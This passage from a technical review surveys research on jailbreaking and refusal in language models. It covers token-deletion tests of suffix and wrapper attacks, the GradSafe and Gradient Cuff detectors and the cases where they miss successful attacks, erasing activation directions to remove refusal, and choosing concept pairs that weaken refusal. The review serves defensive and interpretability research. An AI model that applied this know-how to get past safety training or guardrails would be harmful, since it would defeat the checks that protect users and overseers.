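| Llama-3-8B | 88.4 | 93.6 | 96.8 | 65.0 | 78.5 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.6 | 96.0 | 98.7 | 68.5 | 71.5 | 70.0 |

Both techniques made every model answer more safe prompts, but also more unsafe ones. In three of the four models, steering raised the answer rate by more percentage points for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, although the rate for safe prompts had less room to rise. This suggests that the words that trigger needless refusals also contribute to many justified ones. The researchers did not run a control that suppressed randomly chosen words, so some of the increase could come from disturbing the model in general.

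### Single tokens in successful attacks

Deletion tests can also find the tokens that a successful jailbreak prompt needs. In *SoK: a Comprehensive Causality Analysis Framework for Large Language Model Security*, Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) tested 1,000 successful attacks, of which 500 used optimised suffixes and 500 used wrappers that an automated search had refined while keeping them readable. They replaced each token in turn with a padding token, ran the model again and asked GPT-4o whether the new answer was harmful. They counted an attack as broken if any single replacement stopped it.

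| Model | Suffix attacks broken | Fluent wrappers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 73.4% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.8% | 31.4% |

Zhao and colleagues also calculated an average causal effect for each distinct token. This is the share of successful attacks containing the token in which replacing it changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. For suffix attacks on Llama-2-7B, the highest values approached 0.7, and the top tokens included "Sure" and pieces of the chat template. For fluent wrappers, no token exceeded 0.15.

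The prominence of "Sure" and template markers fits what Qi and colleagues found about the first few words of an answer. A suffix that imitates the end of the user's turn or the start of a compliant reply affects how the model begins its answer. A fluent wrapper appears to depend on a situation that many words describe together, so deleting one word leaves most of the description intact. As in the example with two alarming words, the words can matter together even when each token has a small effect on its own. Measuring their joint effect would require deleting phrases or whole sentences.

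*SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests a similar difference in defences. It attributes one guardrail's disappointing results to its method of altering individual tokens, which appears to work mainly against optimised suffixes.

Some features of the experiment limit how exactly these numbers locate sensitivity:

- The formula sets no minimum number of prompts per token. A token that appears in three attacks and breaks two of them gets 0.67.
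- The verdict can change because the model refuses or because its answer becomes harmless or garbled. Replacing a word in the harmful request itself could have either effect.
- The verdict is yes or no, so a token that raises the chance of a harmful answer from 60% to 95% will often show no effect.

Even with these limits, the gap between the two attack types is large and appears in all three models. Word-level sensitivity therefore depends on how the attack works, and finding which words matter in suffix attacks would not show which words matter in role-play or persuasion attacks.

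Zhao and colleagues then tried to use token effects to detect attacks. For each token, they measured how much replacing it changed the model's scores for the first word of its answer. They summarised these changes with statistics such as the mean and spread, and trained a small classifier on them to separate attacks from ordinary instructions. They evaluated it by F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The classifier scored between 0.80 and 0.87 for fluent wrappers, but only 0.43 to 0.60 for suffix attacks. Labelling every prompt an attack would score 0.67 on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and ordinary prompts.

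The attacks with the most concentrated causal effects were thus the hardest to detect from those effects. Zhao and colleagues suggest that statistics computed over whole prompts of varying length can hide a change at a single token. The token tests were also slower, taking 2.9 to 4.4 seconds per prompt. The best two of the three classifiers that used activations took at most 0.14 seconds and had F1 scores of at least 0.977 on the same suffix attacks. But the ordinary instructions in the test were harmless, so a classifier could do well by recognizing harmful requests, whether or not they contained an attack.

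### GradSafe

Two detectors from 2024 used gradients to decide whether to block a prompt. For the first, *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) pair the prompt with the one-word reply "Sure" and calculate the loss, which is high when the model gives that reply a low probability. They then take the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, not the input as in the word-level methods above, to measure how the weights would have to change for the model to comply. Their idea is that making a safety-trained model comply with any harmful request would change certain weights in a similar way.

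To find those weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Xie and colleagues used only two safe and two unsafe prompts:

1. They calculated the gradient for each of the four prompts and cut every gradient matrix into its rows and columns, which produced about 2.5 million slices.
2. They averaged the two unsafe gradients to get a reference for each slice.
3. They compared each prompt's slices with the reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones.
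4. They kept the slices in which the unsafe prompts' average similarity exceeded that of the safe prompts by more than 1. This left about 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns, or roughly 200,000 slices.

A new prompt's score is its average similarity to the reference over these slices. GradSafe blocks the prompt if the score exceeds 0.25.

Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts, and on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. They measured how well it ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about the share of unsafe prompts in the data for a random one. GradSafe scored 0.755 on ToxicChat and 0.936 on XSTest. Llama Guard, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned to classify unsafe content, scored 0.635 and 0.889. At its fixed cut-off, GradSafe flagged 67% of the unsafe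 prompts in ToxicChat, and 75% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe.

Further tests support the idea that GradSafe relies on safety training. With the Llama-2 base model, which has no such training, its XSTest score fell to 0.574, compared with about 0.44 for random ranking. Pairing prompts with an apology scored 0.914, almost as good as pairing them with "Sure", but the neutral word "I" scored only 0.687. The choice of unsafe reference prompts had a moderate effect. When the researchers drew two at random from a pool of ten, the score averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042.

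These results measure the recognition of harmful requests. Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, and the labels in both datasets describe the prompt, not how Llama-2 responded to it. Flagging a blunt request that the model would always refuse counts as a success, so the detector could score highly and still miss most of the attacks that work.

### Gradient Cuff

The second detector measures sensitivity to the input. In *Gradient Cuff*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) define a refusal loss as the probability that the model's answer contains no refusal phrase, so the loss is high when the model complies. They estimate it by sampling ten answers and searching them for phrases such as "I cannot".

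In the first step, Gradient Cuff rejects the prompt if fewer than half of the ten answers comply. Otherwise, it estimates how steeply the refusal loss changes around the prompt. A keyword search has no derivative, so the program adds small random vectors to the embeddings and observes the effect:

g = Σᵢ [(f(e + μuᵢ) − f(e)) / μ] × uᵢ

Here e is the prompt's embeddings, f is the estimated refusal loss, and uᵢ is a random vector that the program scales by μ = 0.02 and adds to every token's embedding. The program tries ten random vectors and samples ten answers for each, which makes 110 answers including those from the first step. It rejects the prompt if the length of g exceeds a threshold. Hu and colleagues set the threshold on benign prompts so that the two steps together would reject no more than 5% of them.

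They tested six types of attack, each based on 100 harmful requests. The average refusal rates in the table include refusals by the model itself after a prompt has passed both steps.

| Model | Attacks refused: first step only | Attacks refused: both steps | Benign prompts refused: both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 69.8% | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 29.6% | 74.3% | 3.4% |

The gradient step therefore added a lot, especially on Vicuna, the less cautious model. Optimised suffixes produced particularly large gradients. On Llama-2, the median length of g for these attacks was 1,013, against a threshold of 429. When Hu and colleagues searched for suffixes that would keep working after small random changes to the embeddings, the median fell only to 930. Like the single-token replacements, this indicates that such suffixes are fragile. Attacks that rewrite prompts automatically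 were harder to stop once they could respond to the defence. The refusal rate for one such attack on Vicuna fell from 69% to 36%.

Sampling noise can make g large even when the slope isn't steep. Suppose the model complies with a prompt 70% of the time, and changing the embeddings doesn't affect that rate. Ten samples will often contain six or eight compliant answers. Dividing a chance difference of 0.1 by 0.02 then gives an apparent slope of 5 in that direction. If the model always complies, every batch contains ten compliant answers and the estimate is zero. The second step therefore tends to catch prompts that the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses, while an attack that works every time, even after small changes, will pass.

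Refusal rates also overstate how much harm the detector prevented. GPT-4 judged that only 16.2% of the attacks on Llama-2 succeeded without any defence, so most of the prompts that Gradient Cuff rejected posed little danger to that model. With Gradient Cuff, 2.8% succeeded. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in the prompt, had a refusal rate of 76.3%, which was lower than Gradient Cuff's, but only 1.9% of attacks succeeded against it. Hu and colleagues explain that the random changes often destroyed the prompt's harmful meaning, so the model answered without doing harm. On Vicuna, Gradient Cuff had a higher refusal rate than SmoothLLM, and fewer attacks succeeded against it (13.0% compared with 23.5%).

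Generating the 110 answers on Vicuna increased the time per query from 0.4 to 4.6 seconds, even though the program generated many answers in parallel, and increased memory use from 26 to 42 gigabytes. A prompt that fails the first step needs only ten answers and therefore much less computation.

### How later tests rate the two detectors

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, tested both detectors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and recorded the share of attack prompts that each detector let through and the share that then produced a harmful answer. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) separates the same two quantities for AI systems that act in the physical world, because an instruction that passes the guardrail may still fail. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results, with the share let through converted to the share blocked.

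| Type of attack | Success, no defence | GradSafe: blocked | GradSafe: success | Gradient Cuff: blocked | Gradient Cuff: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 7.8% | 39.0% | 7.7% | 92.9% | 2.2% |
| Optimised suffix | 13.0% | 22.0% | 13.0% | 85.8% | 7.3% |
| Fluent wrapper | 2.0% | 95.0% | 1.0% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Request split into parts | 10.0% | 58.0% | 10.0% | 94.3% | 2.5% |
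| Translation | 4.4% | 8.3% | 4.4% | 83.9% | 1.6% |
| Several turns | 22.7% | 0.7% | 22.7% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 10.0% | 37.2% | 9.8% | 92.3% | 2.4% |

Of every 1,000 attack prompts, GradSafe blocked about 370, but only about 2 of those would have produced a harmful answer, so it hardly reduced the number of successful attacks. This was clearest on the attack that splits a request into parts, where GradSafe blocked 58% of the prompts but none of the ones that would have succeeded. If blocking had been unrelated to success, it would have stopped more than half of the successful prompts, so its score predicted success worse than chance on this attack.

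This is likely because GradSafe depends on the same safety training as refusal. The model usually refuses prompts that look harmful enough to produce the familiar gradient pattern, and an attack that disguises the request well enough to get an answer may also remove the pattern. Luo and colleagues found a similar reversal with signals from inside the model when they audited intent scores.

Gradient Cuff was much more useful, since it cut the mean success rate by about three quarters. But the attacks it let through were still more dangerous than those it blocked. They succeeded about 31% of the time (the mean success rate divided by the mean share let through), whereas the blocked attacks would have succeeded about 8% of the time without a defence. This difference is partly built in, because Gradient Cuff's first step rejects prompts that the model already refuses most of the time. Optimised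 suffixes, which had looked easy to catch on Llama-2, had the highest remaining success rate in this test.

The low success rates came with false alarms on harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues report that Gradient Cuff wrongly blocked many prompts in several sets of benign requests, although Hu and colleagues had measured a false-alarm rate of only 2% to 3% on their own benign requests. Token Highlighter, a 2025 method from the same team that weakens the words with the largest gradients, cut the mean success rate to 3.3% but had a high rate of false alarms. According to Zhang and colleagues, it can wrongly flag harmless words as critical.

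Both 2024 detectors were slow in this test. GradSafe added 3.2 seconds per prompt and about 51 gigabytes of memory, and Gradient Cuff added 40 seconds, while the model needed 0.9 seconds to answer. Gradient Cuff used 1.8 gigabytes of extra memory, far less than in the original test, so it probably generated fewer answers in parallel. Zhang and colleagues' own detector needs no gradients. It asks the model to grade a prompt from 0 to 100, once for harmfulness and once for harmlessness, and uses the probabilities the model assigns to the possible grades. It let through 2.5% of the attacks, and 0.1% succeeded, with a delay of 0.8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues were comparing rivals with their own method, and different settings might have helped the older detectors. But tuning the cut-off would not change GradSafe's ranking of prompts, which put the successful attacks on the wrong side.

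## Interventions on activations: does refusal depend on one direction or many?

Deleting a word changes everything the model computes from it, so word-level tests can't show which internal change made the model stop refusing. Researchers can instead change the model's activations directly and observe how its behaviour changes. In 2024, such experiments suggested that refusal depends on a single direction. Later studies found several directions, but they didn't all test the same thing. For example, a direction that can switch refusal on and off need not be the one that best predicts which requests a model will refuse.

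### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations at the template tokens after each instruction. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. This difference in means gave one candidate direction per layer and position. They then tested the candidates on a separate set of prompts to choose among them. The model had to answer harmful instructions when they erased the direction, refuse harmless ones when they added it, and otherwise behave much as before.

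"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports experiments on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Erasing one direction in the models' activations made refusals much rarer and produced answers that a safety classifier judged unsafe. Adding that direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

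Erasing the direction was less effective in Llama-2 models when they had a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. On another set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% without a system prompt and 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. For Llama-2-70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%, while Qwen 7B hardly changed. Arditi and colleagues found that the content of the system prompt didn't fully explain the difference. So something besides the erased direction could still prevent harmful answers in the Llama-2 models.

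### What causal control leaves open

These experiments show that changing activations along the direction changes whether the model refuses, but not that the direction represents harm. A difference in means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts, such as topic and wording, and the researchers chose the final direction for its effect on refusal rather than for how well it tracked harm.

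A direction can cause refusal when added and prevent it when erased, even if part of the direction has no effect on refusal. Suppose an activation has two entries, where the first represents harm and the second controls refusal, and the model refuses whenever the second exceeds 2. If the average activation is (3, 4) for harmful instructions and (0, 0) for harmless ones, the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). Erasing this direction from (3, 4) leaves (0, 0), so the model answers. Adding (3, 4) to a harmless activation makes the model refuse. The direction (0, 1) would have the same effects on refusal, but erasing it from (3, 4) would leave (3, 0), so the model would answer while still representing the request as harmful. Evidence that real models have separate harm and refusal directions suggests that something like this can happen in them.

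### Searching for other directions that control refusal

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients instead of averages to find refusal directions. They started with a random direction and adjusted it until erasing it stopped refusals of harmful prompts, adding it caused refusals of harmless ones, and erasing it had little effect on answers to harmless prompts. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, these directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, or better, and had fewer side effects. Erasing the difference in means from Qwen2.5-14B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 70.8 to 63.3. Erasing the optimised direction lowered it only to 67.9. The difference in means therefore probably contains information that has little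 to do with refusal, like the first entry in the example.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for cones, which contain every combination of several perpendicular directions with no negative weights. The cone built from (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Directions sampled from these cones controlled refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

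A cone like this doesn't prove that refusal has several mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two activation entries exceeds 1.5, and a harmful request produces (1, 1). Erasing either entry, or any direction between the two, leaves a sum of at most 1, so the model answers. Adding two units of any of these directions to (0, 0) gives a sum of at least 2, so the model refuses. Every direction in the two-dimensional cone therefore passes both tests, even though the decision depends on a single number, the sum.

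Perpendicular directions may also affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers, because those layers compute their output from the altered activations. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if erasing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer.

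They found several directions that approximately met this condition and stopped refusals more often than random directions did, although each new one tended to be less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of them together steadily raised the attack success rate, and with four or more it exceeded the rate for the difference in means. Erasing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase. These results are better evidence than the cones that refusal has several separable contributions, but those contributions could all feed into one decision, as the two entries do in the example.

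An optimised direction might also be one that no real text affects. To check this, the researchers trained prompt suffixes to reduce Gemma 2 2B's activations along the first of their independent directions. These suffixes worked, and they jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as erasing the direction did. Changing the prompt can therefore affect activations along at least one direction other than the difference in means. However, the researchers optimised all the directions towards the same example answers and refusals, which they had generated using the difference in means. Other examples might have led to more distinct mechanisms.

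In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse several kinds of jailbreak and compared its activations before and after training. They broke the change into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounted for. In the first ten layers, one direction accounted for nearly all of the change. The number of directions needed to account for the change peaked around layer 20.

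The largest direction predicted refusal and responded mainly to harmful subjects. Smaller ones responded to features of particular jailbreaks, such as words that set up a hypothetical story or mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play wrappers. The hypothetical-story direction tended to weaken the largest direction in a later layer, while the ChatGPT direction tended to strengthen it. When Pan and colleagues erased one small direction, the model could no longer refuse one type of automated rewriting attack but could still refuse the others. Erasing the largest direction removed its ability to refuse altogether.

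These small directions may be specific to the training data, which consisted largely of known jailbreaks. The method also can't detect features the model had before this training, including any general recognition of harmful content.

### Refusing for different reasons

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of prompt. Some were safety categories, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others were categories such as incomplete questions, questions that treat the model as a person, and benign prompts that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

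Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the activations of three models and tested them on 200 prompts, half of which each model had refused before the intervention. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on prompts that called for refusal and at least 93% on benign ones. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused. Directions derived from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, those from questions about the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, and those from safety prompts produced warnings about harm or illegality. The researchers conclude that the directions act as a single control for whether the model refuses, but that the choice of direction changes the style of the refusal.

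The refusal rates are similar partly because the intervention is strong. Once a model refuses nearly everything, no direction can have a larger effect than another. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker interventions and found broadly the same trade-off between justified and needless refusals, although the non-safety directions took effect more gradually. At least one direction was an exception, since the one for incomplete questions left Qwen-7B's refusal rate at about 50%, where it had started.

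Erasing the directions revealed larger differences. On a pooled set of prompts that the models had refused, erasing the direction for core safety requests stopped 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama-3-8B and 1.8% in Gemma. Erasing a single direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%, respectively. The same paper also reports that erasing the safety direction stopped most refusals of safety-related prompts, and it is unclear how this fits with the low figures above. But the gap between the safety and mixed directions shows that the result depends heavily on which prompts go into the average.

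Some of the differences between the 11 directions could also come from topic or wording. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 213 sets of four prompts matched in topic and format. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as a detail about a fictional person, and another asks for something it should refuse on safety grounds. The other two are close variants that it should answer. In models from three families, the directions for the two types of refusal were mostly shared, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

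Son and colleagues also tested whether a classifier trained on one type of refusal worked on the other. Classifiers trained on safety prompts were 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge prompts, but those trained on knowledge prompts were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. A high cosine similarity between two average directions therefore doesn't make them interchangeable.

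Needless refusals may be more varied than justified ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that capturing 80% of the variation in activations across prompts takes more dimensions for needless refusals than for refusals of harmful prompts. The extra dimensions could simply reflect a wider range of topics, because this measurement doesn't show which differences in activations affect refusal.

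*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test so far of how many directions control refusal. It defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it. Using more directions should improve control up to that number, after which control should level off, both when the researchers add the directions to activations and when they erase them. An intervention counts as successful only if the output remains coherent.

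Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct tested interventions on one, two, three and five directions. One direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and adding more brought little improvement. Three methods of extracting directions from activations gave comparable control, and in Qwen they did so with several distinct directions. But when the prompt told the model to refuse every request, including harmless ones, even five directions did not reliably control refusal.

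That second result concerns a different cause of refusal. A model that declines to explain nuclear fusion because its instructions forbid all help may rely on whatever it uses to follow instructions in general. The result also depends on how Wang and colleagues found their directions. They used standard summaries of activation differences and did not optimise the directions for control, so a more effective subspace of five or fewer dimensions may exist.

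### Predicting which requests a model refuses

A direction that controls refusal might not distinguish the harmful requests a model is about to refuse from those it is about to answer. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, published in July 2026, examined this using forced openings. With a noncommittal opening, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts and answered 29. Comparing these two groups should isolate the decision to refuse better than comparing harmful with harmless prompts, because every prompt was harmful and the opening was the same. The groups could still differ in topic or severity.

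The difference in mean activation between refused and answered prompts predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.648, hardly better than the harm direction's 0.640. A search over every layer and the first four generated positions raised the best single direction to 0.727. This was the best of many attempts on only 70 prompts, so it probably overstates the direction's performance on new prompts. A full linear probe, a classifier that learns a weight for every entry of the activation, reached about 0.85.

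Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the full probe scored 0.06 to 0.12 higher than the best single direction. Single directions scored between 0.76 and 0.85 in that comparison, so 0.727 is not a general limit. The full probe had no advantage in SmolLM2-1.7B, which is from another model family.

The gap in the Qwen models shows that a difference in means is not the best direction for predicting refusal. The paper interprets the gap as evidence that the decision is spread over several dimensions, but it doesn't show how many dimensions the decision has, because a linear probe also ranks prompts by their projection on one direction, given by its weights. Suppose the activations are (2, 1) and (5, 4) for two refused prompts and (1, 1) and (4, 4) for two answered ones. The difference in means is (1, 0), which correctly ranks three of the four pairs of a refused and an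 answered prompt, for an AUROC of 0.75. The direction (1, −1) scores both refused prompts 1 and both answered prompts 0, for an AUROC of 1. It does better because it subtracts variation unrelated to the decision.

The study also looked for a compact causal support, meaning a small part of the network whose removal would end refusal without damaging other behaviour, but found none. Removing any single attention head or all the attention in a middle layer left refusal unchanged, and more drastic removals made the output incoherent. The study didn't test individual neurons in the feed-forward networks or sparse autoencoder features.

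This is consistent with the earlier experiments that erased a direction. Many heads and layers can write information to the same direction, so removing one head or layer may make little difference. The July study tested directions for a different purpose, to restore refusal after a forced opening. Adding the direction that separates refused from answered prompts restored no refusals. But adding the average difference between the model's activations during a normal refusal and during the attack restored refusal on 74% of new prompts, compared with 0% for a random vector of the same length. The paper describes this as transferring a full state rather than a single direction, but an average difference is also one vector, so a single vector can restore refusal if it comes from the right comparison.

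### Sparse autoencoder features tied to refusal

A sparse autoencoder feature is a learned direction meant to represent one concept. Researchers can link a feature to refusal by checking when it is active or by comparing its direction with the refusal direction, but only changing its strength and observing the model's output tests whether it causally affects refusal.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, combined the second and third methods in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer, they selected the ten features most similar to the refusal direction. They then estimated how replacing each feature's value on a harmful prompt with its value on a comparison input would affect the first word of the answer. Activation patching would measure this exactly, but it needs a separate run of the model for each feature. They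 instead used attribution patching, which approximates the effect by multiplying the change in the feature by the gradient of the refusal measure. If a feature falls from 5 to 1 and the gradient is 0.2, the estimated effect is 0.2 × (1 − 5) = −0.8.

Yeo and colleagues kept the 20 features with the largest estimated effects and tested them by changing their strength while the model wrote whole answers. Testing whole answers matters because a feature can affect the first word without affecting the rest. When they applied attribution patching to all features without first selecting those near the refusal direction, it often picked irrelevant ones. But they acknowledge that, because of this selection step, the method can't find refusal features far from the refusal direction.

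They repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and suppressing these shared features led to more harmful answers than suppressing the category-specific ones. They therefore called the shared features refusal features and the others harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for much larger sets of random features. This suggests that refusal features depend partly on harm features, although the names are based on how widely each feature appeared, not on an independent test of its meaning.

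Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why their 11 directions had such similar effects. For each category, they selected the ten features whose activation frequency differed most between refused harmful prompts and answered benign ones. A small core of features appeared across the categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few. Adding the average direction of a category's ten features increased both justified and needless refusals, while random features had much weaker effects. The shared features would explain the similar refusal rates, and the others would explain the differences in style. The labels of individual features are less certain, because they were written with the help of a language model and some of the same features were labelled as relating to harm in one dataset and to the model's limited abilities in another.

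### Do the findings conflict?

A direction can control whether a model refuses even if it predicts refusal imperfectly. Suppose the model in the four-prompt example refuses when the first entry minus the second exceeds 0.5. Adding 1 to the first entry makes it refuse both prompts it had answered, and erasing the first entry makes it answer both prompts it had refused. The difference in means, (1, 0), therefore controls every decision, although it ranks only three of the four pairs correctly. A strong intervention can override differences between prompts that are important for predicting the model's normal behaviour.

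A direction may contribute to refusal even if erasing it has no effect, and if erasing it stops refusal, erasing other directions may stop it too. In the earlier example of a model that adds two entries, erasing either one stops refusal when the threshold is 1.5, so both are necessary. If the threshold were 0.5, neither would be necessary because the other would be enough, just as deleting one of two alarming words can have no effect. Joad and colleagues cite research that found such backups in real models, where some refusal features stay inactive until researchers suppress earlier ones.

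Findings conflict more on refusals unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues stopped most refusals in a varied set using one direction derived from mixed prompts, while Wang and colleagues could not reliably control refusals with five directions. The two studies used different prompts, and neither tested its directions on the other's prompts, so it is unclear whether refusals caused by an instruction to refuse everything need more dimensions or whether the right direction has yet to be found. For safety refusals, the evidence that one direction can be enough is much more consistent, but it comes from open models and mostly from tests that treat refusal as a yes-or-no outcome. It may not extend to models that give partial answers.

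### Which concepts lower the refusal score

An attacker changes the prompt, not the activations, so it also matters which concepts in a prompt could weaken refusal. Peng, Deng and colleagues (2027) estimated this for Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, a conference paper posted online in July 2026. They trained a linear probe to distinguish refusals from other responses and used its output as a refusal score. This score is a projection onto one direction plus a constant, so the study measures effects on a single refusal signal and can't show whether there are others.

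To find concepts, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 65,536 features. They then activated one feature at a time throughout 5,000 harmful requests and measured the average change in the refusal score. Some features are naturally over 60 times as strong as others, so they set each one to a fairly low level within its own normal range. Using the same level for every feature would have pushed some far beyond their usual values and barely changed others.

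Most concepts changed the score by well under 1%. The strongest lowered it by up to about 30% in Llama and Ministral, but by only about 2% in Qwen. These percentages are relative to each model's average score, so a fall of 30% doesn't mean 30% fewer refusals. The comparison between models is also rough, because each has its own probe. For some concepts, the score fell at first and then rose as the researchers increased the strength, which a gradient measured at the original prompt would not show.

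Peng and colleagues also measured whether two concepts together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = (change from both) − (change from the first alone) − (change from the second alone)

If one concept lowers the score by 3, another by 2 and both together by 7, the interaction is −7 + 3 + 2 = −2. A negative value means the pair weakens refusal by more than the sum of the separate effects. The researchers used strongly negative pairs to choose combinations of wrappers and compared these combinations with single wrappers, random combinations and pairs chosen by adding the separate effects. The chosen combinations had the highest first-attempt success rate in all six pairings of a model with an attack, by 2.5 to 5.6 percentage points. There were only ten combinations per model, but the consistent result suggests that measuring one concept at a time misses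 part of what makes a wrapper work.

The list of important concepts depends partly on the autoencoder. When Peng and colleagues changed its random starting point, training data or number of features, 32 to 38 of the 50 concepts that lowered the score most had a match in the new list.

Finally, they compared the internal effects with the results of real attacks. They turned concepts into wrappers and used the wrappers in six existing attacks on the three models. Wrappers based on the concepts that lowered the refusal score most had a mean success rate of 72.6%. The rate was 69.4% for concepts with almost no effect on the score and 68.0% for concepts that raised it. The differences may be small partly because most of the attacks already worked well on Llama and Ministral without these wrappers. Still, a concept's measured effect on refusal did little to predict how often a wrapper based on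 it would succeed.

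## What successful jailbreaks change inside the model

Adding or erasing a direction shows what can control refusal, but real attacks may work by changing something else. To see what an attack changes, researchers compare a model's activations on a harmful request it refused with its activations on a jailbreak version it answered. They have proposed two main explanations. The first is that the attack weakens harm recognition, so the model treats the request as harmless. The second is that the model still recognizes the harm, but this recognition no longer leads it to refuse. In Chen and colleagues' theory, the second change would appear mainly as a terminal source. A defence that monitors harm recognition could catch the second kind of attack but would miss the first.

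The model's answer can't show whether a jailbreak lowered the model's recognition of harm or counteracted it. Suppose a model refuses when 2h − w exceeds 1, where h is its recognition of harm and w is the effect of the text wrapped around the request. A plain harmful request has h = 1 and w = 0, which gives 2, so the model refuses. An attack that lowers h to 0.4 and leaves w at 0 gives 0.8, and so does an attack that leaves h at 1 and raises w to 1.2. The model answers in both cases, so researchers have to measure h to distinguish them.

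### Jailbreak vectors

Early evidence favoured the second explanation, because the Vicuna model could still distinguish harmful from harmless instructions during a jailbreak. But that evidence came from one model and two types of attack. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026; preprint 2024) studied 26 types of attack, 352 harmful requests and seven models in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. For each attack that worked well on a model, they ran 282 requests with and without the attack. The average difference in activations, measured at the last token of the prompt in a middle layer, is the jailbreak vector for that attack and model.

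The vectors for different attacks pointed in similar directions. In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, their average cosine similarity was between 0.49 and 0.66. They were much less similar to the vectors for translation into Italian, which didn't work as an attack, and for happiness, an unrelated concept.

Ball and colleagues then subtracted each vector from the activations at every token while the models processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, including jailbreaks of other types. Nearly all of these jailbreaks failed. The vector for optimised suffixes, which are meaningless strings, stopped every jailbreak in the three models where they tried it. So very different attacks appear to share some internal effect.

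To test whether this common effect is a loss of harm recognition, the researchers computed a harm direction. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with mostly the same words, then averaged the difference in last-token activations between the two versions. In most models, activations for successful jailbreaks were much less similar to this direction than those for plain harmful requests. The drop was much smaller in MPT 7B. Attacks that caused a bigger drop weren't always more successful. Asking for the answer as a poem caused one of the biggest drops, yet it succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A role-play attack that caused a smaller drop in Qwen1.5 14B succeeded 96% of the time.

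The most informative test removed the harm direction from each jailbreak vector and repeated the subtraction. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks that still succeeded.

| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without the harm direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5% | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3% | 0.1% | 29.6% |
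| MPT 7B | 71.4% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.3% | 0.0% | 58.3% |

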